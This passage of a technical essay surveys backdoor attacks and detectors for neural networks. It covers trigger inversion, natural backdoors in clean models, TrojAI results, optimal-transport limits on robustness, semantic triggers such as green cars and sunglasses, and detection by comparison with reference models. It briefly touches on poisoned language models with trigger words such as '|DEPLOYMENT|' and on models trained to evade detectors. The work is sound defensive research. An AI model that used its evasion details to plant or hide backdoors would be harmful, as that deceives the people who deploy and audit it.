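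About 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed the alteration at a particular group, people chose that group 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size derived from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. As with the goldfinch that became a pineapple, the direction of the shift matters as well as its size.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues that this kind of sensitivity is unavoidable. Its bounds apply to every image classifier, including human vision. For example, a few lines can depict a recognizable object, yet a line across an image of n by n pixels covers only about n of the n² pixels. The share of pixels needed to add a meaningful shape therefore shrinks as the resolution increases.

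### Removing a class's own features

A detector could avoid the octagon mistake if its search did not use the features that define the target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) developed such a method in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Most detectors compute a score for each class and look for an outlier. The score of a backdoored target class reflects both its own features and the trigger, while the scores of other classes reflect only their own features. A class with very distinctive features can therefore cause a false alarm in a clean model, or hide the real target in a backdoored one.

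Yang, Miller and Kesidis explain the idea with a simple classifier that has one weight vector for each class. The highest score an input of length 1 can get for a class is the length of that class's vector. Suppose the target class's vector has a part of length 5 from its own features and a perpendicular part of length 12 from the backdoor. Its total length is √(5² + 12²), or 13. If another class's own features are strong enough to give its vector a length of 13 too, the two classes have the same highest score. But if the search may only use directions perpendicular to each class's own features, the highest scores become 12 for the target class and 0 for the other.

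For a deep network, the method has three steps:

1. Take about ten clean images of a class and find the internal features that the network needs to recognize it.
2. Run an existing detector for that class, with a penalty for patterns whose internal features resemble those.
3. Repeat this for every class and look for an outlier as before.

In the octagon model, the penalty would make the search less likely to draw the second symbol. Yang, Miller and Kesidis don't give results for individual pairs of similar classes, but one of their three image sets consists of German traffic signs, many of which share a shape and differ in the symbol. The table shows how often three detectors correctly cleared untampered models, without and with the new penalty. Each figure comes from testing ten models five times each.

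| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD | 86% → 96% | 76% → 86% | 78% → 88% |
| Neural Cleanse | 72% → 70% | 62% → 74% | 10% → 28% |
| PT-RED | 62% → 72% | 42% → 66% | 100% → 100% |

MMBD looks for the input with the widest gap between one class's score and the next highest, and does not measure the size of a change. PT-RED and Neural Cleanse do measure size. PT-RED, for example, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model output another class when added to images of one class. The penalty helped MMBD on all three image sets, but helped the size-based detectors unevenly. With it, Neural Cleanse did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and still wrongly flagged clean TinyImageNet models in 72% of the tests.

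The penalty also helped MMBD find real backdoors. On CIFAR-10, its detection rate rose from 66% to 96% for square patches that affect a single source class, but only from 0% to 20% for warped images. These tests were deliberately hard, because the attackers poisoned no more images than they needed for a successful backdoor.

The method assumes that at least some of the trigger's features don't belong to the target class. An attacker can try to break that assumption by building the trigger from the target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested this by blending pieces of a dog's face into other pictures and training the model to classify them as dogs. This trigger resembles the junco's beak, but it was planted. MMBD with the penalty still detected the backdoor in every test at opacities up to 0.5, and in 90% of tests at 0.8. It detected only 40% of backdoors from an attack that trains the network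 to represent triggered and clean inputs alike, though MMBD without the penalty detected none.

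## Small shifts that flip clean models by accident

A detector that recognizes real class differences can still raise a false alarm. A small shift may change a clean model's output even though the correct label stays the same, as when the model relabeled hummingbirds as juncos. The transport criterion would wrongly attribute such a flip to a backdoor. How often this would happen depends on how common these weaknesses are and how closely they resemble planted triggers.

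### A change computed for each image

Adversarial examples are the most familiar accidental flips. Someone who has the finished model calculates how its output responds to each pixel value, then moves every value slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each value, which keeps the summed change to at most 96, about a third of Yan and colleagues' cat–dog distance. Changes within that limit can flip the output of a network trained without defenses on most inputs.

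Some planted triggers shift an image more than this. Barni and colleagues' wave, at an amplitude of 20 levels, shifts an image of the same size by about 153. A size limit high enough to catch the wave would therefore also catch ordinary adversarial examples.

Proposition 4.1 does not exclude adversarial attacks either, because W(P, P′) does not require every image to change in the same way. An attack defines a P′ just as a trigger does, so the criterion, taken literally, would label nearly every undefended classifier as backdoored.

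One remedy is to count only changes that many images share. An attacker chooses a trigger in advance, whereas an adversarial attack computes a new change for each image. Neural Cleanse already counts only shared changes, since it searches for a single pattern.

But "the same change" is hard to define, because some planted triggers vary from image to image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks in which a fixed function computes the trigger's pattern and position from the image. If any fixed function of the image can be a trigger, so can the procedure that computes adversarial examples.

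The paper, which has the same lead author as *Model Orthogonalization*, doesn't fully avoid this problem. Tao and colleagues call a model exploitable if some function g makes it assign most inputs of one class to a chosen target. They say that using the same g for all inputs separates backdoors from many adversarial attacks, but their formula doesn't limit how strongly g may depend on the image. Their search restricts g by trying only certain families of functions. One family overlays a pattern through a mask, and another passes the image through an encoder, a single adjustable layer and a decoder.

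### One pattern for many images

Even the strictest version of the remedy, one fixed pattern added to every image, still flags some clean models. Researchers have found universal adversarial perturbations, single faint patterns that make a clean model misclassify images of many classes. As with the wave, the transport cost is roughly the size of the pattern.

A universal perturbation doesn't target a particular class, so the wrong outputs can fall in various classes. An examiner could therefore also require that most images end up in one class, but natural backdoors meet that condition too.

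Tao and colleagues took 20 kinds of planted backdoor from earlier research and searched for natural equivalents in 56 downloaded models that had been trained on clean data in the standard way. Of these models, 20 were for ImageNet, 20 were for CIFAR-10, 14 classified text and 2 analyzed computer programs. For the image models, a natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind, using a measure of size suited to that kind. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

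In one example, a planted trigger in an ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the picture, about 48 by 48 pixels. In a clean VGG16 model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. If each pixel has three color values between 0 and 1, the planted trigger can change a picture by at most 6,912 and the accidental one by at most 1,452. A test that flags every trigger below a size limit would therefore flag the accidental trigger whenever it flagged the planted one. This is a single pair of models, and an attacker can choose a smaller patch, but it shows that accidental triggers can be smaller than planted ones.

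The next table shows how well several kinds of natural trigger worked on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target classes per model and reported the highest success rates, so the rates for a typical target would be lower.

| Kind of change | Average attack success rate in clean models |
|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 88.31% |
| Patch that varies with the image | 83.58% |
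| Faint blend over the whole image | 86.39% |
| Sinusoidal wave | 68.65% |
| Change of style, such as sunrise colors | 89.78% |
| Half of the image replaced | 99.95% |
| Slight warping | 31.50% |

The count of 315 includes some doubtful cases. A picture that is half cat and half airplane has no clear correct label, and Tao and colleagues are not surprised that replacing half an image flips the output. For other triggers, too, they used a size limit instead of human judgments, so a few of the flips may be correct, or at least defensible. This doubt hardly applies to a patch that covers 0.9% of a photograph and makes a model give nearly every picture the same label.

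Warping is an exception, because the search found no warp that reliably flipped clean models. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural way the attack twists fine lines. If a slight warp sends nearly every image to one class, an examiner has better reason to suspect tampering than if a small patch does. But this evidence comes from the kind of change, not its size, and failing to find a natural warp does not prove that none exists.

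Clean text classifiers have similar weaknesses. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped one sentiment model's predictions on 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues found triggers of at most ten words with success rates above 80% for all 14 text models. Adding five instructions also exceeded 80% success on the two program-analysis models.

### Where natural backdoors come from

The training data seems to matter most. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on models that had different architectures but were trained on the same images. Most triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest flipped about half of the test images on some models, compared with 10% by chance. The team also retrained one network several times, changing one setting each time, such as the learning rate. Smaller batches of training images lowered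 the success rates by around 20%, but the triggers still worked about half the time or more.

This is probably because models trained on the same pictures pick up the same superficial cues. An examiner could therefore test a recovered pattern, whatever its size, on clean models that other people trained on the same data. If the pattern flips those models too, it probably exploits such a cue. A planted trigger should not work on them unless the attacker happened to choose a pattern that was already effective. The check requires suitable clean models, and it would miss a natural trigger that works on only one network.

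Tao and colleagues also found a difference when they tested STRIP, a defense that screens inputs while a model is in use. STRIP overlays other pictures on the input and measures how much the output varies. A planted trigger tends to force the target class despite the overlay, so unusually steady outputs are suspicious. STRIP mostly failed to catch natural triggers. For patches aimed at images of every class, it missed fewer than 20% of triggers on only 3 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that these triggers rely on features the model normally uses, which the overlaid pictures also contain.

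They count this as a failure, because an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor as easily as a planted one. It is more encouraging for someone investigating sabotage, who needs a test that responds to planted triggers and ignores natural ones. Size-based scanners do not make that distinction. Neural Cleanse found 24 of the natural backdoors, ABS found 53, and DualTanh found 65, all of them patches. A scanner that reports a natural backdoor has found a real vulnerability, but it would be wrong to conclude that someone planted it.

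### What TrojAI found in its clean models

The TrojAI evaluators needed to know whether accidental weaknesses were distorting their competition. They preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. Across twelve rounds, which included both image and text classifiers, 126 of the 1,730 clean models (7%) were suspects by this measure. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

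These figures count mistakes that several detectors shared, and do not prove that the models had natural triggers. The evaluators therefore compared the suspect models' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of models from the same round. In round 4, the only setting that stood out was adversarial training, which was usually stronger for the suspect models. Yet the organizers had introduced adversarial training partly to prevent false alarms. In round 5, half of the suspect models were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no such mistakes, so the cause remains unknown.

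For round 11, the evaluators searched for natural triggers directly. The models classified traffic signs in 256-by-256-pixel images. The evaluators optimized patches of three sizes for both clean and backdoored models, placing them either in the top right corner of the image or on the sign. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, about as much as the planted polygon triggers did.

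Large patches almost always worked on both clean and backdoored models. The smallest corner patches, 16 pixels wide, typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. At every size, success rates were broadly similar for the two kinds of model, and slightly lower on average for backdoored ones. The size of a working patch was therefore little help in telling whether a model had a backdoor.

The clearest difference was that only backdoored models had a long tail of small patches on the sign with very high success rates. Of the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on a source class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same target class as that trigger. Most of these patches also looked like the planted trigger, so the search had evidently rediscovered it. Once the evaluators removed patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models had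 similar success rates again.

The content of a patch mattered as much as its area. Black squares and random noise in the corner had no effect at any size, while optimized patches of the same size could be highly effective. On the sign, a small black patch sometimes worked, but less well than an optimized one.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are usually less severe than planted triggers, which the evaluators designed to work nearly 100% of the time. They also conclude that natural vulnerabilities do not appear to have distorted the competition's scores. They put the success rate of small patches on the sign at no more than 80%. As worded, this limit applies to patches that share a class with a planted trigger, which contradicts the results above, so they presumably mean the patches that don't.

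A limit on success rates would not apply to other models. The natural patch in Tao and colleagues' VGG16 model succeeded 93.82% of the time, and an attacker may accept a less reliable trigger. The round 11 models also had varying amounts of adversarial training, unlike most models in public repositories.

The experiment also doesn't settle how often detectors mistake natural triggers for planted ones. The evaluators set out to test whether clean models with more effective patches also caused more false alarms, but Reese and colleagues don't report that correlation. In round 11, at least half of the teams misjudged only 1 of 108 clean models, even though patches worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. Detectors tuned to a known family of triggers can apparently avoid most of these mistakes, but a team that doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect has less information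 to work with.

### Shortcuts that are not small

Reese and colleagues also describe natural vulnerabilities that involve large changes. Suppose a model learns to recognize schools in satellite photographs partly by their soccer fields. If a military base adds a soccer field, the model may mistake the base for a school. The field covers many pixels, and nobody has tampered with the model.

To look for such shortcuts, the evaluators trained a classifier on the Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million satellite images in about 60 categories. They then compared its error rates under different conditions, such as the hour or the amount of cloud. If it gets m of n images of a class wrong under one condition and m′ of n′ under another, the score is

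S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p = m/n, p′ = m′/n′, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. A score far from zero means that the difference is unlikely to be chance. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had a score of −14.3 against those from the rest of the day.

The evaluators tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, which exaggerates the effect somewhat but can't fully explain a score of 14. The comparison also assumes that the hour is independent of everything else that affects the image. If most of the morning pictures came from one region, the region could be the real cause. The evaluators call the analysis exploratory and leave it to later work to test whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

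The final report doesn't estimate how common natural trojans are in large language models. Its chapter on them defines them as harmful behaviors that arise from patterns in ordinary training data, but its experiments use only planted triggers. In versions of the model Gemma 2 poisoned with the words "thick" and "seriously", each trigger word received more attention (more weight in the model's internal calculations) than in the clean version, in a test with five prompts per trigger. The comparison with naturally occurring triggers has not yet been done, so the evidence on text comes from smaller classifiers like those Tao and colleagues examined.

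### The lowest error any classifier can reach

If the classes lie far apart, why do clean models flip so easily? A theorem about optimal transport separates how much robustness the geometry of the classes allows from how much training achieves. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) study the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when two classes are equally common and an adversary may move any input by a distance of up to β.

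If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are at most 2β apart, the adversary can move each one halfway, making them identical. A classifier has to give identical pictures the same label, so it gets either the cat or the dog wrong. If the pictures are more than 2β apart, the adversary cannot make them identical.

This suggests an unusual ground cost: 0 for a pair at most 2β apart and 1 for any other pair. Let C be the transport cost between the two classes under this ground cost. It is the smallest possible share of pairs that remain out of reach when someone matches the cats with the dogs. The lowest error rate is then

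L* = (1 − C)/2.

The first half of the proof is the argument about pairs. A share 1 − C of the pairs can meet, and the classifier gets at least half the images in those pairs wrong. The second half shows that some classifier makes no more errors than this. For finite samples, this follows from a classical result on matchings: if at most k pairs can be matched within reach, then removing some set of k images leaves no cat within reach of any dog. A classifier can then get all the other images right, even if it misclassifies those k.

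Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof of a similar result.

The earlier example on a line, with source points 0 and 2 and target points 5 and 7, shows how this works.

| Largest shift allowed, β | Pairs that can meet | C | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2 with 5 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0 with 5, and 2 with 7 | 0 | 50% |

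With shifts of up to 0.5, a classifier that divides the line at 3.5 makes no errors, so perfect robustness is possible for these classes. The clean model that divides the line at 2.2 gets one of the four points wrong, because a shift can move 2 to 2.5.

C counts the pairs that are out of reach, whereas the class separation W(P, Q) averages distances. In the earlier case where 1% of cats had to move only 1 to become dogs, W was still about 297, but an adversary with a budget of 0.5 could make 1% of the pairs meet, which forces an error rate of 0.5%. A large W therefore makes robustness plausible for most inputs but doesn't guarantee it for all.

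### What the image sets allow

Pydi and Jog calculated the lowest possible error for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the closest pair in Yan and colleagues' table. It stays at zero even when every pixel value can change by up to 40 of 255 brightness levels, five times the 8 levels that defeat an undefended network. So for these images, the distance between the classes doesn't force the model's predictions to flip at 8 levels.

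Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images per class from classes 3 and 7 of each image set, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10. The lowest possible error was zero for changes of up to about 0.2 per value, or 51 levels. Defenses at the time classified images robustly only for changes of up to 0.1.

They also compared the limits for Euclidean distance with actual networks that had undergone adversarial training. CIFAR-10 needed a much larger change than MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, before even the best possible classifier would be reduced to guessing. By this measure its classes were the farthest apart. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a change of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. The best-separated classes had the least robust networks. (CIFAR-10 images also have about four times as many values, which by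 itself tends to increase Euclidean distances.)

These limits apply only to the sampled images. Pydi and Jog doubt that any classifier could be perfectly robust to large changes on the full population of cat and dog images. To approximate a more varied population, they surrounded each image with a cloud of random noise. When the noise level was half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the lowest possible error at a Euclidean change of 3 rose from zero to at least 25%. The theorem also assumes that changes within the budget never alter the correct label, but human raters have shown that some do.

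L* is the error of the best function of any kind, including one that memorizes where every training image lies. Such a function may be useless on new images, and there may be no known training method that finds a better one. "Poor training" here means only that the model falls short of what the geometry permits, which can happen even when the developers were careful.

Retraining on the same classes supports this reading. Tao and colleagues hardened a clean CIFAR-10 model against the patches their search had found. The success rate of new patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Adversarial training worked less well. On ImageNet models with weaker adversarial training, natural patches within the size limit still worked more than 70% of the time. With the strongest setting, patches had to exceed the limit to work, but accuracy on clean images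 fell from 75.80% to 56.13%.

### Why ordinary training leaves cheap flips

Bhagoji and colleagues' analysis of normally distributed classes suggests why a classifier can be accurate without being robust. Suppose an input has 3,072 features, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. One strong feature averages 2 in the first class and −2 in the second. The other 3,071 are weak, averaging 0.05 in the first class and −0.05 in the second. An adversary can change every feature by up to 0.1.

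The most accurate classifier on unaltered inputs adds up all the features, weighting each by its average. Each faint feature is nearly useless alone, but together they carry more information than the strong one. The classifier's error rate is 0.03%, compared with 2.3% for one that uses only the strong feature.

If an adversary subtracts 0.1 from every feature of the first class, the faint averages change from 0.05 to −0.05, so all 3,071 of them point to the wrong class. The more accurate classifier then mislabels 87% of the inputs. The classifier that uses only the strong feature mislabels 2.9%, the lowest error any classifier can reach against this adversary.

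Ordinary training favors the first classifier because it does better on clean data. The resulting clean model has something very like a trigger, a single fixed pattern that flips most inputs of one class to the other.

Whether this flip counts as planted under the transport criterion depends on the ground cost. If that cost is the largest change in any feature, the shift is 0.1 and the class separation is 4, a ratio of 1 to 40, so an examiner would flag the model. If it is the sum of absolute changes, the shift is 307 and the class separation is 311, so an examiner would not flag it.

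## Planted behaviors triggered by meaning

Clean models can flip after a small shift that nobody planted. Conversely, the transport criterion misses a planted backdoor when the trigger is a large change, because the shift is not far smaller than the class separation. It also misses the backdoor when the trigger is a property that some inputs already have, because nobody shifted anything. A trigger is semantic when it is a meaningful, naturally occurring property of the input, such as the color of a car.

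### Green cars

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) studied models that many participants train together without sharing their data. It used three properties that some car pictures in CIFAR-10 already had: green paint (30 pictures), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall in the background (12). A single update from one malicious participant made the joint model label such cars as birds almost 100% of the time, while its accuracy on other pictures stayed the same. The test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three unseen pictures per property, so it is weak evidence about green cars in general. The backdoor faded as honest participants continued training.

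Bagdasaryan and colleagues define a semantic backdoor as one that works on unmodified inputs. When the trigger is a green car, anyone who photographs one sets off the backdoor, even without knowing it exists. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) reuses the striped walls and adds pictures of Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker labels as trucks.

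A sticker turns the source distribution P into P′, but nobody adds anything to the green cars. Let P₀ be the distribution of other cars, P₁ that of green cars, and q the share of cars that are green. The source class is then the mixture P = (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁, and the nearest equivalent of P′ is P₁. Its transport cost is

W(P, P₁) = (1 − q) W(P₀, P₁),

because the green cars can stay where they are. With 30 green cars among 6,000, q is 0.5%, so the cost is almost exactly the distance between two natural subsets of one class.

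That distance includes every way in which green cars happen to differ from other cars, such as the angle of the photograph or the scenery, so it does not measure the size of an edit. It can also exceed the class separation. If other cars lie at 0 on a line, birds at 4 and green cars at 6, the green cars are farther from the other cars than the birds are.

A rough calculation suggests that a change of paint color alone can exceed the limit of 75 that DHBE sets for its patches. Repainting a red pixel (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in green (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) changes it by 1.4 in total. If the paintwork covers 300 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, the change adds up to 420, more than five times the limit.

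People still call a green car a car, so the model's new output is wrong. But the error barely affects overall accuracy, which would fall by 0.05 percentage points if the model mislabeled all 30 green cars among CIFAR-10's 60,000 pictures. An examiner who thought to test green cars separately would find the backdoor without measuring any distance, but there are too many possible properties to test them all.

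### Objects, reflections and pairs of people

Other large or natural triggers do change the scene or the picture. The table compares their distributions with those for green cars.

| Trigger | Source distribution | Triggered distribution | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green paint | Cars of other colors | Green cars | None, since nobody edits a picture |
| Sunglasses | Photographs of people without them | Other photographs of the same people wearing them | Roughly the area covered, though the photographs differ in other ways too |
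| Reflection | Clean photographs | The same photographs with a faint second scene on top | Total light added |
| Two people together | Photographs of one person | Photographs that also show the second | A whole person, if someone pastes them in |

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested everyday objects as backdoor triggers on real faces. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects. In one standard network, six of the objects triggered the backdoor at least 98% of the time. Earrings did so only 69% of the time, although they are about as big as the temporary tattoos, which reached 99%. The difference was due to position, since the rate for earrings rose to 99% when the researchers digitally moved them onto the face.

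Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, used black and white versions of masks and sunglasses as triggers and found that changing only the color affected how well the attack worked. An object's area is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model.

*Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used many different reflections, like those in a shop window, as a single trigger, with success rates between 75% and 92% on five image sets. The reflections spread over the whole picture and vary from one picture to the next, but they only add light, so the average picture brightens by exactly the average amount added. The upper and lower bounds on W(P, P′) therefore coincide, and W(P, P′) equals the average total of added light.

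For traffic signs, two distortion measures in the paper imply typical changes of about 9 and 14 brightness levels out of 255. Barni and colleagues' wave has an amplitude of 20 levels, which is about 14 on the same scale. A reflection can therefore shift an image much more than a small patch does and still look ordinary to a viewer.

A trigger can also be a combination of objects. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier attacks in which objects activate a backdoor only when they appear together. An attacker could do the same with two people, so that neither face has any effect alone. A search that starts from photographs of one person would then have to add the other's face, so the change to the input would be about as large as a face.

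### Where the search breaks down

The transport criterion starts by wrongly assuming that a planted trigger is a small shift. Trigger inversion implements that assumption as a limit or penalty on the trigger's size. A tight limit excludes triggers such as a bandana or a reflection, but loosening it admits the accidental patches that made ABS flag most clean models in round 2 of TrojAI.

Even an unlimited search may not find a trigger such as a green car, because Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern at one fixed position. The car's position varies between pictures, so a green rectangle that matches the car's paint in one picture would cover the road in another.

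Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models with each of their six working triggers, using each volunteer in turn as the target.

| Trigger | Attack success rate (VGG16) | Backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colored dots | 100% | 60% |
| White tape | 98% | 30% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 10% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 0% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 0% |
| Bandana | 98% | 0% |

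Trigger size may explain why defenses fail on the bandana and the sunglasses, but not why they fail on the tattoos. Wenger and colleagues suggest that defenses may also fail because real objects resemble features that the network already uses for clean faces. They found that the network's internal activity was fairly similar for faces with and without an object, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. This matters most for defenses that compare activity, but a trigger built from familiar features could also leave less of a separate shortcut for Neural Cleanse to find.

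Neural Cleanse also missed the reflection backdoor in a traffic-sign model, whose anomaly index stayed below 2. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes earlier trigger searches as limited to small, localized patterns and proposes a search for wearable triggers.

### Testing the network's units

Sun and colleagues avoid the search for a small pattern. Their detector, SODA, changes the activity of units inside the network and watches the effect on each class. It needs a small set of clean images, which don't have to contain the trigger, and works in four steps:

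1. Feed clean images to the network, raise one unit in the last hidden layer by 1, and record how much each class's score changes. Repeat this for every unit.
2. For each class, list the changes across all units and compute their correlation with the average list for the other classes.
3. Flag a class as the target if its correlation is unusually low.
4. Find the source class by looking for clean images that already receive an unusually high score for the target. Discard pairs of classes where this happens in both directions, since they are probably just similar.

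Raising the units artificially matters because clean images may never activate the ones that respond to the trigger. In a digit model that mislabeled an 8 on a blue background as a 3, the correlation for class 3 was 0.45, while the other nine classes had correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. The outlier formula from Neural Cleanse gives class 3 an anomaly index of about 4.4, compared with 1.5 for the class with the next lowest correlation.

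Sun and colleagues tested 14 backdoored and 7 clean models on six image sets. The triggers were all existing properties of the images, such as green cars, T-shirts with horizontal stripes and kangaroos on grass. They also ran several older detectors, including EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues' check for false alarms, which outputs a probability that the model has a backdoor.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | With the right classes | Clean models flagged |
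|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 of 14 | 14 | 0 of 7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 of 14 | 0 | 3 of 7 |
| K-Arm | 7 of 14 | 0 | 3 of 7 |
| EX-RAY, probability above 60% | 9 of 14 | – | 0 of 7 |

The two detectors that rely on patch size did no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse flagged a larger share of the clean models than of the backdoored ones. EX-RAY did noticeably better, perhaps because it both searches for a patch and compares features.

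Repairs based on small patches failed too. Tao and colleagues' class hardening, which had worked well on TrojAI backdoors, removed only one of the 14 semantic backdoors and lowered accuracy by 11.1% on average. SODA's repair, which adjusts only the connections of the suspicious units, reduced every attack success rate to zero while lowering accuracy by about 2% on average.

SODA's perfect score is based on few models. Sun and colleagues trained four more clean models to check whether uneven class sizes cause false alarms, and SODA flagged none of them. But even with no false alarms in 11 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence. Sun and colleagues also tried training a backdoored model to hide the differences that SODA measures. It escaped detection only when its accuracy fell below 22%.

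### Repairing face models

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam et al., ICCV 2025) describes a way to repair a model already known to be backdoored. The method averages the network's internal activity over clean images of each class to get a prototype for that class. It then retrains the network on clean images, penalizing changes in activity that point from a class's prototype toward that of the backdoor's target class. Because the penalty depends on the direction of these changes, the method doesn't depend on how many pixels the trigger covers.

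They tested it on celebrity photographs, with ten people per trigger. The sunglasses were real, while the tattoos and masks came from Snapchat filters.

| Trigger | Attack success rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.19% | 4.97% | 93.33% | 71.67% |
| Tattoo | 72.10% | 2.40% | 78.40% | 86.53% |
| Mask | 99.69% | 3.33% | 69.23% | 63.46% |

The repair removed most of the backdoor behavior in all three cases, but the sunglasses model lost more than 21 percentage points of accuracy. Ordinary retraining on clean images kept that model accurate but left its attack success rate at 74.45%.

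The basic version requires the target class as an input, and Amula and colleagues suggest finding it with Neural Cleanse. This reintroduces the size assumption, and Neural Cleanse flagged only 10% of Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses models. A second version avoids this step by treating every class in turn as the target. It reduced the sunglasses backdoor's success rate to 1.67%, but accuracy fell further than with the basic version, to 63.33%.

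Amula and colleagues call their method the first defense against semantic attacks, but Sun and colleagues had published SODA the year before.

### Comparing a model with trusted ones

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) consider a consumer protection authority testing a company that trains models for customers. The authority poses as a customer, supplies a dataset and a training recipe, and checks whether the model it gets back contains a backdoor.

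The planted behavior here has no source class. The attacker adds an entire outside category to one of the model's classes, for example by labeling pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The model has only ten classes, and none of them is right for an apple, so there is no correct label that could stay the same and no class separation W(P, Q) to compare a shift with.

The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, using outside categories that it picks. To compare two models, it gives them the same inputs, computes the cosine distance between their class scores for each input, and takes the standard deviation of these distances. A suspect model's score is the median of these standard deviations across its comparisons with the clean models. The authority sets the threshold at the score that best separates its own clean models from its backdoored ones.

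Berta and colleagues report their results as Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table covers CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. "Robust" means the authority asked for adversarial training, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Imagenette.

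| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models, ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EX-RAY, test images | – | – | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.64 | – | – |

A J of 0.86 means that 26 of 28 models were classified correctly. The perfect scores are probably slightly too high, because Berta and colleagues chose their distance measure after comparing many options on the same groups of models. On VGGFace2, the same measure reached only 0.50 with test images and 0.71 with training images.

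SODA's poor results are consistent with its earlier success because the triggers differ. Sun and colleagues relabeled a rare part of a known class, while Berta and colleagues added a category that was new to the model. SODA also looks for a single class that stands out. When Berta and colleagues planted a backdoor in all ten CIFAR-10 classes, SODA's J was 0.14 on ordinary models, while the comparison with reference models was perfect.

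A dishonest company could train its backdoored model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues included such models in a harder test with 25 clean and 25 backdoored models. J fell to 0.48 with ordinary test images, even though the authority now had 180 reference models. It was 0.72 with artificial images, which an algorithm designs to look unlike a class's real members but still make the model assign that class's label. For a model with the fruit backdoor, the algorithm produced fruit-like pictures that the model labeled as horses.

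The method depends on knowing the training data and recipe, so it can't assess a finished model that a company trained on private data. It also costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse the reference models. And a company that cut training short to save money could fail the test without having planted anything.

### Distances between texts

Text has no direct counterpart to pixel distance. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no word lies a small fraction of the way from "good" to "bad". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so changing its input means replacing whole tokens. Applying optimal transport to text therefore requires a different ground cost.

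Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute but does not measure differences in meaning.

| Change | Edit distance | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug is safe" to "The drug is unsafe" | 2 | Reversed |
| "The physician arrived" to "The doctor arrived" | 8 | Almost none |
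| "Is solar power safe?" to "Is nuclear power safe?" | 4 | A different question |
| Adding the string "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" to a question | 12 | None for most readers |

If a trigger adds a fixed string of k characters to every text, the transport cost under edit distance is exactly k. Pairing each text with its own triggered copy gives k as an upper bound. No coupling can have a lower cost, because the average length grows by k and a single edit changes the length by at most one.

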